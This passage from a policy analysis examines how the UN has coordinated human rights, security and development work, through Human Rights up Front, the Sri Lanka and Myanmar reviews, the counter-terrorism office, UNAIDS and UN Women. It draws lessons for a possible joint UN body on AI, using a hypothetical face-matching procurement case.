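The most practical innovation was a series of regional quarterly reviews. Officials from the departments and agencies dealing with politics, peacekeeping, development, humanitarian aid and human rights met to compare warning signs in each region's countries and agree on a response. They could refer the hardest cases to a group of senior officials chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General.

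These meetings addressed a weakness seen in 2009, when warnings reached different offices at different times. They also gave human rights staff a regular place in discussions that had often excluded them. But the initiative gave nobody new authority over an agency's projects or money. A review could recommend that UNDP suspend a programme, but UNDP could decline. By the test set out earlier, this is coordination, though it could lead to integration when an agency chose to act on what it heard.

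The initiative faded after Ban left office. Guterres, who succeeded him in 2017, replaced the quarterly reviews with monthly ones and made them part of a broader effort to prevent crises. In 2018 the General Assembly's budget committee cut funding for a post in his office that supported the initiative, and diplomats blamed pressure from China and Russia. Guterres issued a Call to Action for Human Rights in 2020 and a UN Agenda for Protection in 2024, which repeat many of the initiative's commitments. But the UN has been losing the human rights advisers it would need to meet those commitments.

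### Myanmar: quiet diplomacy or public pressure

Human Rights up Front was meant for countries like Myanmar. After decades of military rule, its generals began to share power with civilians around 2011, and foreign governments were eager to support the change. But the government denied citizenship to most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and violence there in 2012 drove about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, into camps.

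Myanmar's 2014 census is an example of how a development project could become part of a human rights problem. The UN population fund, UNFPA, helped run the census, and the government had promised that people could describe themselves as Rohingya. It withdrew the promise just before the count began, and the census left out about a million people in Rakhine. In the face-matching case, two million people are similarly missing from the identity register.

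UN officials disagreed for years about how to respond. One group wanted to keep the government's trust, raise abuses privately and use development aid to reduce tensions in Rakhine. The other thought private appeals were failing and wanted the UN to criticise the government openly. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission found that the violence amounted to crimes against humanity, and called for an inquiry into the UN's conduct.

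Guterres gave the job to Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala who had also run one of the UN's regional commissions. His review, published in June 2019, found "systemic and structural failures" that had prevented a unified strategy, according to UN News (2019). It described the UN as "relatively impotent" in working with Myanmar's authorities to reverse the trend in human rights.

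Rosenthal found that senior officials in New York could not agree whether to use quiet diplomacy or public pressure, and that they received conflicting reports from the field. The resident coordinator reported to UNDP on development, but the political, humanitarian and human rights departments also dealt with the country and had different expectations of her. Whether she spoke up or kept quiet, she would have pleased some of her superiors in New York and angered others. Former UN staff told the BBC in 2017 that she had discouraged them from pressing the Rohingya's case, which the UN's office in Myanmar denied.

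Only the Secretary-General had authority over both groups, and neither Ban nor Guterres imposed a single strategy before the exodus. Such disputes usually reach the top only when one side is confident of winning or the situation is so bad that the press is asking questions. Meanwhile, the UN pursued both approaches. Public criticism by one UN office made private appeals by another less effective, and the government could deflect some of that criticism by pointing to friendlier officials.

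Rosenthal declined to blame any individual. He called the responsibility collective and said the Security Council shared it because it had given the Secretariat too little support. He worked alone and produced a much shorter report than Petrie's panel, with far less documentary evidence, so his caution about naming people was reasonable. But nineteen campaign groups had asked for an investigation to ensure accountability as well as draw lessons, as Human Rights Watch (2019) and 15 other organisations reminded Guterres that September.

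Collective blame gives officials little reason to behave differently next time. But it would have been unfair to punish a coordinator for failing to settle a dispute she had no power to settle. If the rules had specified who should choose between the two strategies, and by when, Rosenthal could have judged whether that person had done so.

### Was the cause political?

One objection is that a better structure would have made little difference, because powerful states didn't want the UN to act and the two governments controlled what it could do. Both reviews partly support this. The panel on Sri Lanka wrote that "above all" the UN had lacked the political support of member states. Many countries regarded the LTTE as terrorists and were content to see it defeated. China, which has a veto in the Security Council, protected Myanmar's government.

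Governments also had many ways to obstruct the UN, and a reorganisation in New York would not have stopped them from denying visas to its staff. Sri Lanka expelled several coordinators or warned them that their visas were at risk, and rejected proposed replacements who had experience of crises. Both countries refused to let the UN human rights office open a full office.

But UN officials in Sri Lanka made some of the worst decisions without being forced to by anyone outside the UN, and they needed no government's permission to choose otherwise. They did not mention government fire in the briefing to diplomats, kept the human rights adviser out of meetings, and did not tell member states the full circumstances in which UN staff had left the Wanni.

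Political support also depends partly on information. From early February 2009 a small group of Security Council members wanted a formal meeting on Sri Lanka, but the panel found that a lack of information from the Secretariat had hampered them. In May 2009, just after the war, the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution based on Sri Lanka's own draft, which praised the government. In March 2012 the same council called for justice. The panel attributed the change partly to new reports and a British documentary, although the UN had long had access to much of their material. Criticising Sri Lanka was also easier by then, because the war was over and critics could no longer be accused of helping the LTTE to survive.

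Myanmar shows that good information is not enough to make the Security Council act quickly. From August 2017, satellite images and the accounts of hundreds of thousands of refugees left little doubt about what was happening, and Guterres wrote to the Council about it within days. The Council agreed on a statement that November. It did not adopt a resolution on the country's crisis until December 2022, almost two years after the army seized full power in a coup. China, Russia and India abstained from the vote.

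Petrie's panel also described a success in Nepal. In 2005 the UN sent about 15 international staff there, and a small political and human rights operation worked alongside the country team. The operation helped bring about a ceasefire and end attacks on thousands of civilians within about a year. Several Security Council members and neighbouring states informally backed it. The panel thought Sri Lanka might have accepted something similar if other states had pressed for it. That is possible, but doubtful given that the government refused almost everything else.

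A better structure probably could not have stopped the killing in either country. It might have given states earlier and more consistent facts, and it might have let the UN attach conditions to its help. There is some evidence for the second possibility. In September 2009 Ban wrote to Sri Lanka's president that the UN could not go on supporting closed camps, and the government later let people leave sooner than it had planned. The approaching presidential election may have mattered more than the letter, but this is the closest Sri Lanka came to integration, because a human rights objection set a limit on aid.

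The camps for suspected LTTE fighters show how easily such conditions can fail. The UN largely refused to work in them because of reported abuses and the lack of a proper legal basis for detention. The International Organization for Migration, which was not then a UN agency but belonged to the country team, helped build them anyway. The government in the face-matching case could similarly avoid conditions, because the supplier will sell it the whole package on credit.

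Even so, the UN has a better bargaining position when a government wants to buy an AI system than it had in Sri Lanka or Myanmar. An army winning a war has little reason to give up its campaign for UN aid, but a government seeking $30 million in outside funding for a welfare system has good reason to accept limits on how the police may use it, as long as the UN's offices ask for the same limits.

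## The UN counter-terrorism office: one coordinator for security, development and rights

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) is responsible for getting the UN's offices to make the same requests of a government on terrorism. Nobody had that job in Sri Lanka or Myanmar. UNOCT's purpose is to carry out a single strategy that covers security, development and human rights. It is part of the Secretariat, so the Secretary-General can give it orders. A joint AI body would have a very similar task, so UNOCT's record is the closest thing the UN has to a test of one.

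### One strategy in four parts

The General Assembly adopted the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy in 2006. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank Global Center on Cooperative Security, describes the strategy as a departure from the military response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, because it also dealt with human rights and the causes of terrorism. The review draws on discussions with more than 100 campaign groups, governments and UN officials, and argues for much stronger rights protection.

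The strategy has four parts. The UN calls them pillars too, but they don't match its three portfolios one for one.

| Pillar | What it covers | Closest portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| I | Conditions that help terrorism spread, such as unresolved conflict, discrimination and economic exclusion | Development |
| II | Preventing and combating terrorism | Security |
| III | Building states' capacity to do so, and strengthening the UN's role | Security |
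| IV | Human rights and the rule of law as the basis for all of it | Human rights |

Governments have repeatedly promised to pursue all four pillars of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy in a balanced way. They could agree on the strategy in 2006 partly because it does not define terrorism, so each government decides who counts as a terrorist. Between June 2023 and June 2025, independent UN human rights experts sent 232 letters about alleged abuses in the name of counter-terrorism, concerning more than 17 million people. The government in the face-matching case could likewise call its former rebels terrorists, which would make the police search function look like a counter-terrorism project.

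### The office and the Compact

Guterres and the General Assembly created UNOCT in 2017, with its own under-secretary-general. The office absorbed the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, which Saudi Arabia had funded and led since 2011, and inherited the centre's budget, structure and political ties. UNOCT's duties include coordinating other agencies' work, helping governments build counter-terrorism capacity, and raising money.

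UNOCT coordinates through the Global Counter-Terrorism Coordination Compact, an agreement among UN bodies and a few outside organisations such as Interpol. Guterres launched the Compact's main committee in December 2018, according to UNOCT's *Coordination Committee and Working Groups*. The Compact has 46 members and observers, and UNOCT calls it the largest inter-agency framework across the UN's work on security, development and human rights. The head of UNOCT chairs the committee, and UNOCT staff run the secretariat.

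Eight working groups do the detailed work under the four pillars. UNDP and UNESCO are vice-chairs of the group on preventing violent extremism, which met four times in 2023. The human rights office chairs the group on human rights, the rule of law and support for victims of terrorism, and UNOCT is its vice-chair.

The Compact has no power to set priorities, enforce standards or settle disagreements between members. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues credit it with reducing some duplication, but the people they interviewed said that agencies mostly cooperated with partners they already had. In 2023 the human rights office led its working group in compiling a table of recommendations from UN human rights bodies, which members could use when planning projects but did not have to act on. Where the Compact's next two annual reports described the group's publicity and advocacy, they mostly covered events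 for victims of terrorism, which UNOCT largely led.

### How a project gets chosen and paid for

Suppose a government wants UNOCT to train its border police. A unit inside UNOCT writes a concept note, and the Programme Review Board examines it together with the donor's agreement. The board checks that the project fits the strategy and the purpose of the UN Trust Fund for Counter-Terrorism, which would pay for it. It can ask the unit for more information before making a recommendation to the head of UNOCT.

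The board seems to do this job properly. OIOS's *Audit of the Trust Fund for Counter-Terrorism* (2023) reviewed ten of the 110 projects that the fund supported from 2019 to 2021, along with the board's minutes, and found that the board met monthly, reviewed proposals in depth and worked effectively. But a board that considers projects one at a time can approve each of them for good reasons and still end up with an unbalanced set. A border training project, for example, clearly fits Pillar II, no matter how much of UNOCT's work already falls under it.

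When UNOCT was audited, a trust fund of voluntary contributions paid for 97 per cent of its budget and 182 staff posts in 12 cities. According to UNOCT, Qatar gave the fund $141.2 million between 2009 and 2025 and Saudi Arabia gave $110.7 million, followed by the European Union with $41.6 million and Germany with $18.0 million. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues put total contributions to UNOCT at $402 million by May 2025, so Qatar and Saudi Arabia together supplied roughly 60 per cent, though the two sources cover slightly different dates.

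Some of this money is tied to a particular place and theme. UNOCT's *2024 Annual Report on the utilization of the financial contribution* covers two Qatari-funded projects, a research hub on behavioural insights and an office in Doha that works with parliaments. Qatar also paid for the Compact's online platform, as the UN Counter-Terrorism Compact (2025) acknowledges in its newsletter.

The auditors found that UNOCT fell behind on four projects worth $1.8 million, all funded by one grant, largely because hiring and travel approval were slow. The donor refused an extension, and UNOCT had to return about $1 million. Its draft risk register listed a loss of funding as a critical threat. A manager in that position has good reason to fear delays, and a serious human rights review causes them. The auditors also criticised UNOCT's plans for dealing with project risks as vague. Their examples were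 weak institutions and unwilling officials, and none involved a government misusing what it had learned.

Governments have since moved some of the cost to membership dues. The General Assembly put 25 of the 182 posts on the regular budget in 2023, and dues now provide roughly a seventh of UNOCT's income. Its regular budget for 2026 is $10.2 million, after a 15.5 per cent cut, while the trust fund provided $65.9 million in 2025.

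### Coordinator and competitor

UNOCT competes for money with the agencies it coordinates. OIOS's *Evaluation of the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism* (2025), which covers 2020 to 2024, found that UNOCT put too much emphasis on its own training and advice for governments and too little on coordinating what other agencies offered. All five of its main branches ran such projects, including the one responsible for coordination. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues add that the branches ended up competing with one another, which fits Herrera and colleagues' point about rivalry inside a single organisation.

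Government officials widely appreciated UNOCT's help, while members of the Compact doubted how effective it was. Both groups had a stake in their answers, since the officials were getting free training and the members often competed with UNOCT for donors. The evaluators thought results had improved in the five countries they studied but were unsure how well the improvements would last. They made five recommendations in May 2025, and UNOCT had completed none of them by October, according to OIOS (2025), though five months is not long.

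UNOCT does run a joint programme with the UN drugs and crime office (UNODC) and three other UN bodies, which helps governments detect terrorists when they travel. UNODC's lawyers help draft the laws and the training, and UNOCT deals with senior politicians. A 2023 evaluation cited the programme as an example of the UN acting as one, although some of the people Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues interviewed said they could not tell which agency was responsible when something went wrong. None of the five partners is a human rights body. The programme is good evidence that security and crime agencies can work together, but it provides little evidence about joint work with development or human rights.

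Development is even less visible in UNOCT's work. UNOCT has joined the UN Sustainable Development Group and sometimes works with resident coordinators, but much of the UN's counter-terrorism work still falls outside the Cooperation Frameworks. A country team could agree on a plan for a region recovering from war without knowing that UNOCT was training the police there.

### How many people work on rights

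Staff numbers are the clearest measure of the balance between the pillars. A campaign coalition's study in September 2025 found major gaps and inconsistencies in UNOCT's published accounts, which make it hard to say exactly how much each pillar receives. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues report the number of people assigned to human rights or gender in counter-terrorism.

| Office | Staff |
|---|---|
| UNOCT's human rights unit | 2, down from 3 |
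| UNOCT's gender unit | 3, down from 4 |
| UN human rights office | 2 |
| Support for the Special Rapporteur | 2 |
| UN Women | 2 |

That makes 11 people, while UNOCT alone had about 200 staff in 2025. The comparison is rough, because some of the 200 do administrative work and UNODC's lawyers teach human rights in their courses. Even so, one officer in New York and one in Geneva cover counter-terrorism for the entire UN human rights office and also chair a working group.

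The three human rights officers at UNOCT had posts on the regular budget, which member states' dues fund. No donor could threaten their jobs, but the recent cuts to dues-funded posts could affect them, while a colleague on a donor's border project was safe until the grant ran out. Unlike UNOCT's other main branches, their section has no budget of its own, and it cannot overrule a project manager.

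The Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to monitor how counter-terrorism affects human rights. Ben Saul, who has held the post since November 2023, told the council in his first report that "the UN has been part of the problem" because it had encouraged authoritarian governments to strengthen counter-terrorism laws in countries without safeguards against abuse. Saul belongs to the Compact, but he can only make recommendations to its other members.

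### A rule for refusing help

Under a UN policy in place since 2011, UN bodies are expected to assess the risks before they support a country's security forces. They must withhold support if there is a real risk that those forces will commit grave violations and the authorities do nothing to correct it. A human rights finding should therefore be able to stop a security project, and a refusal on these grounds would meet the test for integration.

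Each UN body writes its own procedure, nobody checks regularly whether they follow it, and the policy sets no threshold at which support has to stop. UNOCT adopted its procedure in September 2025, eight years after the office was created. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues found little evidence that UNOCT makes its help conditional on a government's human rights record, or that it suspends projects when it cannot reduce the risks. They may have missed some cases, since a project that UNOCT quietly dropped would leave few public traces.

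The partnerships UNOCT went ahead with are easier to check. Although UN human rights experts and campaign groups had accused the Arab Interior Ministers Council of helping governments pursue their critics abroad, UNOCT worked with it on a regional counter-terrorism strategy, which remains unpublished. In April 2025 UNOCT co-organised a conference in Russia on laws against terrorists' use of AI.

The policy also covers only some kinds of recipient. In the face-matching case it would apply to the police searches but probably not to the welfare payments. An official who wanted to avoid the review could describe the whole package as support for the welfare office.

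### What UNOCT has changed

UNOCT accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations in 2023 and said it would seek more donors and more money from the regular budget. It had set up its human rights and gender section in 2022, after years of complaints that rights were an afterthought. According to OIOS, the section has improved staff awareness and UNOCT's internal processes. Interviewees told Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues that other UNOCT staff now ask the gender unit for advice more often. In March 2026 UNOCT opened a public website showing where its money comes from, which campaign groups had long asked for.

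UNOCT was slow to keep some of its older promises. In 2020, an outside evaluator made 16 recommendations about the Counter-Terrorism Centre, and two years later UNOCT had carried out three of them. The unfinished ones included addressing gaps in the funding of its human rights and gender work.

The changes have made it more likely that somebody at UNOCT will raise a human rights concern, and easier for outsiders to see who is paying. They have not given the people who raise concerns any say over whether a project goes ahead. Pillar IV projects tend to run alongside the rest of the programme. A later UN evaluation describes one that trained police in human rights law. A UN working group launched it in 2016, and UNOCT and the human rights office carried it out. Such courses may do some good, but they don't change the other projects.

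### The 2026 negotiations

States had a chance to correct the balance in 2026, when the strategy came up for its ninth review. Saul (2026) gives an inside account in *A House Divided*. He asked governments to rebalance the activities and funding of UN bodies across the four pillars. Many delegations wanted stronger language on human rights, while others wanted more on border security, terrorist financing and AI. In June the United States circulated a much shorter draft that cut references to privacy, surveillance, gender and Saul's post but kept or expanded the passages on AI, biometrics and watch lists.

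Saul has a personal interest in the draft because it left out his job. His article is also not independent of *Beyond Incremental Reform*, by Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues, because Annabelle Bonnefont co-wrote that paper and led the research for Saul's.

Neither the American draft nor anyone else's succeeded. On 1 July the General Assembly renewed the 2023 text almost unchanged. The vote was 140 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and Japan abstaining, according to the UN record of the meeting. Every earlier review had ended in consensus.

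The human rights passages survived with a very large majority, but the distribution of money and staff stayed as it was. The vote matters for an AI body because it shows that governments can support human rights in a text without changing how resources are distributed. A government can vote for balance in New York without giving anything up, but changing the balance would require it to pay for Pillar IV or let somebody else refuse projects under Pillars II and III.

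UNOCT also has a large part in shaping how governments see its work. The office prepared the Secretary-General's progress report for the review, using contributions from others, according to UNOCT's *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. It is also responsible for designing a common framework for measuring the results of UN counter-terrorism work. Saul worries that such measurements will favour quantity over quality. It is much easier to count trained border guards than people whom the police did not arrest because the UN refused to help.

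### How the best-funded portfolio sets the terms

Human rights can be sidelined at UNOCT even if nobody there thinks they are unimportant. Donors offer money for border security, so managers write border security projects and hire border specialists, who then draft the work plans, organise the conferences and write the reports. A human rights officer sees a proposal after the donor has agreed to it and the government is expecting it. By then it is much easier to add a paragraph on safeguards than to ask whether the project should exist.

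Unequal spending does not prove that UNOCT has sidelined human rights. Scanners and databases cost more than legal advice, and a sensible programme might well spend ten times as much on Pillars II and III (combating terrorism and building state capacity) as on Pillar IV (human rights and the rule of law). A better test is whether rights findings change what the larger programme does. Critics argue that they don't, mostly because they know of no cases where this has happened. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) partly supports the critics, since its evaluators also found that UNOCT's work leaned heavily towards Pillars II and III. UNOCT has given no public example of a rights finding that stopped one of its projects, although it would have good reason to publicise one.

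Consolidation could make the problem worse. Under a UN80 plan from September 2025, UNODC's terrorism branch would report to the head of UNOCT as well as to UNODC. The branch has a reputation for careful work on the rule of law and benefits from UNODC's network of more than 90 offices. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues warn that the change could weaken the branch's credibility and disrupt its long relationships with national judges and prosecutors. Their interviewees stressed that UNODC's expertise and wide field presence must be protected. The plan may reduce the real duplication between the two offices, but it would put lawyers who now work at some distance from UNOCT's donors under UNOCT's influence.

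A function other than security could dominate an AI body. In the face-matching case, the donor's $30 million is for digital identity, so UNDP would set the terms. The mediators' warning about rebel fighters would then be as easy to ignore as the error rates raised by the human rights office. If another donor then offered twice as much for street cameras, the police advisers would probably take over.

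The UN's counter-terrorism system contains one arrangement in which a finding about fairness changes a security decision. The Security Council keeps a list of people and groups associated with al-Qaida and Islamic State, and states must freeze their assets and block their travel. Since 2009 an independent Ombudsperson has reviewed requests to be removed from the list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless the Council's sanctions committee overrides the recommendation. States that want to keep somebody on the list therefore have to act, whereas at UNOCT the human rights officer has to persuade a manager to stop an activity.

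The Ombudsperson has no say when states add a name, and cannot force them to reveal secret evidence. The job is also insecure. Richard Malanjum held it on a consultant's contract under the UN's political department and controlled neither his staff nor his budget. He complained that governments tried to influence his cases, and he resigned in March 2025 over the office's lack of independence. His predecessor, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, had raised similar concerns in his resignation letter four years earlier.

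## UNAIDS and UN Women: a joint programme and a merger

UNOCT competes for donors with the agencies it coordinates, and nothing obliges those agencies to follow its direction. Governments built different kinds of body for AIDS and gender equality, two other subjects that concern many agencies. UNAIDS, which started work in 1996, left the agencies as they were and gave them a common secretariat and budget. UN Women, created in 2010, merged four small bodies into one agency. Under UN80, Guterres has proposed closing UNAIDS and merging UN Women with a larger agency.

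### A programme that belongs to its agencies

WHO led the UN's work on AIDS until the mid-1990s. According to Sridhar, Kuczynski and Latulippe's *Background Report for UNAIDS Leadership Transition Working Group* (2008), a draft based mainly on 29 interviews, donors had lost confidence in WHO's management and doubted that it could coordinate agencies that were its rivals. In 1994 the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) created the Joint UN Programme on HIV/AIDS, or UNAIDS. Six agencies sponsored it at first, four more joined around the turn of the century, and UN Women became the eleventh in 2012.

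A cosponsor keeps its own mandate, governing board, staff and money but agrees to fit its AIDS work into a common plan. WHO, for example, advises on treatment, and UNODC works with prisoners and people who inject drugs. The secretariat raises money for the joint programme, publishes figures on the epidemic, and presses governments to act. Nay (2010), in *Why administrative reforms in international organizations fall short?*, calls it largely a "secretariat of UN secretariats".

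Twenty-two governments vote on the UNAIDS board, and the cosponsors and five non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have seats without a vote. The United Nations Evaluation Group's *Institution Background* describes UNAIDS as the only UN entity with civil society on its governing body, although trade unions and employers have long had seats on the governing body of the International Labour Organization. The NGO seats matter because AIDS is common among groups that many governments are reluctant to hear from, such as sex workers and drug users. The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *Communiqué* (2009) records that the executive director's report to the board's December 2009 meeting promoted the rights of men who have sex with men and of transgender people.

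On a similar board for AI, the minority in the face-matching case could tell governments and agencies about the system's errors themselves, rather than through a UN office, but they could not stop the purchase.

### How the agencies divided a shared budget

UNAIDS had a single two-year budget and workplan, approved by its board. The budget was divided among the cosponsors, the secretariat and interagency activities. Cosponsors also spent their own money on AIDS, and the secretariat did not control that spending.

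For the first decade, each cosponsor's share depended on what it had received before. According to Nay, nobody tracked the money properly, and the agencies tended to spend it on small, scattered projects. Donor governments began to complain in 2003 and 2004, after the first evaluation.

In 2005 the heads of the cosponsors' AIDS programmes met privately to divide the money for 2006 and 2007. They agreed on informal criteria for judging the quality and scope of each agency's work, then voted on the shares by secret ballot. The division had never before depended on what the agencies were achieving. Soon afterwards a task team set up by donors and UN bodies asked the secretariat to introduce measurable targets, and by 2007 no other group of UN agencies had a joint budget tied to results in this way. The secretariat cut the number of performance indicators from 126 to 41 for 2008 and 2009, according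 to UNAIDS (2010).

Agencies are well placed to judge one another because they know the work. UNICEF's AIDS staff, for example, know far better than a diplomat whether UNESCO's school programmes are any good. But the agencies that voted in 2005 were also competing for the same money, and a secret ballot protects an agency that marks down its rivals as well as an honest critic. Nay found that the reforms brought more bureaucracy and did not end the competition between agencies.

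The shared budget gave the secretariat some influence over the part of an agency's AIDS work that the budget funded. The secretariat could negotiate targets, ask for reports and point out which agencies had fallen behind. It had no power over a cosponsor's other money, and until the early 2000s it could not make cosponsors discuss subjects that concerned several of them. An interviewee told Sridhar and colleagues that UNAIDS had no money and no authority, "so nobody has to listen to them".

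That was an exaggeration, but the sums were small. The joint budget for 2008 and 2009 was $469 million, or about $235 million a year, which was a little over 2 per cent of the roughly $10 billion the world spent on AIDS in 2007. An agency with a large grant from elsewhere could afford to lose its share of the joint budget.

Even so, the arrangement produced something close to integration. UNAIDS developed the UN's policy on giving clean needles to people who inject drugs, and looked after it until UNODC took the lead. UNODC works mainly on crime and drug control, so a public health finding had entered the policy of an agency with a different purpose. The example comes from a single interviewee, and other people told Sridhar and colleagues that UNAIDS had softened its own advice on needles under pressure from the United States. But the example suggests that a small secretariat can maintain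 an unpopular policy until a larger agency is ready to adopt it.

### Good coordination in Geneva, weak coordination in the countries

Itad's *First and Second Independent Evaluation of UNAIDS* summarises the consultancy's two evaluations of the programme. For the first, which went to the board in December 2002, evaluators read documents, interviewed staff and visited ten countries. They found that UNAIDS had given the world a new and clear set of global aims that people could use to hold leaders to account. The agencies had also agreed on policy at the global level, but they had worked together much less successfully within countries.

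The second evaluation of UNAIDS covered 2002 to 2008 and included visits to 12 countries. It found that UNAIDS had adapted to changing circumstances and formed new partnerships, but it also made 24 recommendations for a more focused, accountable and efficient programme. The board adopted most of them.

Sridhar and colleagues found the same difference between global and national coordination in 2008. Their interviewees credited UNAIDS with speaking for the whole UN on AIDS, and contrasted this with nutrition, on which 14 UN agencies worked without a comparable coordinator. They said coordination within countries was weak and depended heavily on the ability of the local UNAIDS representative.

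The most likely reason is that agencies give up less by agreeing in Geneva. An agency that signs a global strategy gives up nothing in particular, whereas coordinating in a country may mean leaving a grant to another agency. One interviewee said, "No one wants to be coordinated". In 2006 the UNAIDS board asked donors to pay for joint programmes from pooled money, but some continued to fund cosponsors separately, and the growing supply of money for AIDS gave agencies even more reason to run their own projects. The One Funds had the same problem with earmarked grants.

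Global spending on AIDS rose from about $300 million in 1996 to $10 billion in 2007. Many interviewees thought that UNAIDS's campaigning had helped, and it probably did. But in those years drugs also became much cheaper, and a large American programme and the Global Fund began, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to UNAIDS.

UNAIDS's campaigning also damaged trust in its data. In 2007 it cut its estimate of the number of people living with HIV from about 40 million to 33 million, largely because of better surveys in India. Some critics blamed poor methods, while others suspected that UNAIDS had kept the figures high to attract money. That suspicion may well have been unfair, since WHO collected much of the underlying data. Sridhar and colleagues quote one person who proposed that "users of data should not be producers". An AI body that both estimated the dangers of AI systems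 and raised money to address them would invite the same suspicion, and companies that disliked its findings would be quick to voice it.

For a third evaluation, covering 2016 to 2019, Itad interviewed 460 people and received 1,100 replies to an online survey. The summary, UNAIDS's *Evaluation of the UN system response to AIDS*, finds that the division of labour fitted the agencies' roles but was "political and continuously debated". Joint regional work depended on whether the cosponsors' regional offices were willing and able to take part. Itad conducted all three studies, and the same director led the first two, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate evaluators would be. But the interviews by Sridhar and colleagues led to similar findings.

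### What the cosponsors did when the money fell

By 2014 the secretariat had 820 staff and shared a two-year budget of $485 million with the cosponsors. Then donors cut their contributions, and the joint budget could no longer cover what the cosponsors had expected. From 2018 each cosponsor received a flat $2 million a year. Another $22 million a year went to individual countries, where the UN's joint team on AIDS decided which agencies should get it.

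The flat payment ended the link between an agency's share and its results, so it rewards an agency simply for being a member. The choice is understandable when there's little to divide, because fighting over $2 million takes almost as much effort as fighting over $20 million. The country money was the better idea because it had agencies decide jointly at the country level, where the first evaluation had found coordination weakest, although the sum was tiny when spread over dozens of countries.

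Several cosponsors cut specialist AIDS posts or folded the work into wider health and education programmes. This might have helped patients in some places, since a clinic that treats AIDS along with everything else can be easier to run. But it hurt the joint programme, which had relied on each agency having staff who worked mainly on AIDS. A small payment had kept those staff in place, and their agencies did not fully replace it with their own money.

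In its 2023 review, MOPAN credited the UNAIDS secretariat with achievements in areas under the secretariat's direct control. But it concluded that UNAIDS and its secretariat were in a worse situation than in 2016, as Aidspan's *MOPAN assessment of UNAIDS Secretariat* reports. One would expect this of a body with few powers over its members, which can run its own office well and still decline because it depends on what the members and their donors choose to do.

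In the face-matching case, suppose UNDP belonged to a joint programme on AI that paid it $2 million a year, and the programme's secretariat asked it to refuse the donor's $30 million. UNDP would lose much more by agreeing than by leaving the programme.

### The attempt to close UNAIDS

The cuts became much deeper in 2025, when the United States and other donors withdrew money. In June the UNAIDS board approved a plan to reduce the secretariat to less than half its size, with a further transition after 2027 and possible closure by 2030, according to Devex's *UNAIDS faces uncertain future amid UN reform push*. The board was to review progress by June 2027, and ECOSOC took note of the plan in July.

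In September Guterres published his UN80 proposals, which included closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and moving its expertise into other UN agencies. The proposal to close UNAIDS surprised the board, donors and campaign groups, according to Health Policy Watch's *With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’*. In a UNAIDS statement (2025), the board's officers complained that the UN80 report did not reflect what the board and ECOSOC had just decided.

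The UNAIDS board set up a working group in December 2025. By July 2026 the options were a smaller secretariat, a hub hosted by another UN body, or a merger. On 26 October 2026 the board voted unanimously to keep UNAIDS, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

The UNAIDS that survives will be much smaller. Its secretariat has gone from 608 staff to 294, of whom only 19 work at the Geneva headquarters, and its budget for 2026 is $85.1 million. According to Cullinan (2026), in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*, the working group wants it to concentrate on four jobs:

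- leadership and advocacy
- bringing agencies and governments together
- data, targets and accountability
- support for community groups

The cosponsors would take over the technical work, which is close to what the founders intended. The secretariat had taken on a steadily larger role since 1996. In 2008 it had more than 900 staff and had begun to duplicate some of the cosponsors' work, while its country offices complained of having too few people.

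A smaller secretariat that leaves projects to the agencies has less reason to compete with them than UNOCT does. But the plan relies on the cosponsors to lead on AIDS when their own budgets are shrinking and the secretariat will have even less to offer them in return. The cosponsors cut AIDS posts the last time joint funding fell.

The plan is also unsettled. The board's chair has to report the decision to ECOSOC, which created UNAIDS and can still overrule the board. The United Nations had scheduled that report for November 2026, but the council's view was still unclear in early December. The executive director, Winnie Byanyima, leaves at the end of December, and an interim head will probably have to manage the transition. On 13 November, UNAIDS (2026) published a warning from southern African health ministers that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS by 2030.

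Guterres could propose closing UNAIDS but could not do it himself, although the executive director is one of his under-secretaries-general. UNAIDS had its own board, a founding resolution from ECOSOC and organised supporters with seats on the board. Byanyima thanked affected countries, donors and activists for saving it. The same protections would make it hard for a hostile secretary-general or a single angry government to abolish an AI body, but they would also make the body hard to close if it proved useless.

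### UN Women and its three jobs

In 2010 the General Assembly merged four parts of the UN into UN Women: a fund that ran projects, two offices in the Secretariat that advised on policy, and a research and training institute. The merger was fairly easy to arrange because the four worked on the same subject and none was large. Supporters thought the new agency needed at least $500 million a year, but for most of its first decade it received much less.

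The Assembly gave UN Women three duties. It supports governments when they negotiate international standards on women's rights, runs projects in countries, and leads the UN system's work on gender equality, which includes holding the other agencies to account.

These duties can help one another, since an agency with projects in a country learns which laws work. They also conflict, because UN Women competes with UNFPA and UNDP for grants and may at the same time be asking them to report on how well they serve women. UN Women is in a weak position to insist on those reports, because it spent $669 million in 2024, while UNDP's income that year was about eight times as much.

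UN Women's main tool for coordinating other UN bodies is a scorecard that the Chief Executives Board adopted in 2012. Each body rates itself every year against common standards, such as whether it tracks its spending on gender equality and whether women hold half of its senior posts. UN Women collects the ratings and advises on how to improve them. The Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's inspectorate, reviewed the scorecard in 2019. It thought the tool was useful for tracking progress but urged agency heads to make sure their ratings were accurate and supported by evidence.

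A scorecard can change how an agency is run because most directors want to avoid explaining bad marks to their boards. It needs no money and no authority over anyone. But it measures general practices, such as having a policy or training staff, and doesn't help decide whether a particular project should go ahead. UNDP could earn full marks on an AI scorecard for requiring human rights assessments of digital projects and still fund the whole face-matching package.

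Joint funding seems to have done more. In Albania, the One Fund paid for a gender programme in which UN Women worked with three larger agencies that it had no power to direct.

### Merging UN Women with the population fund

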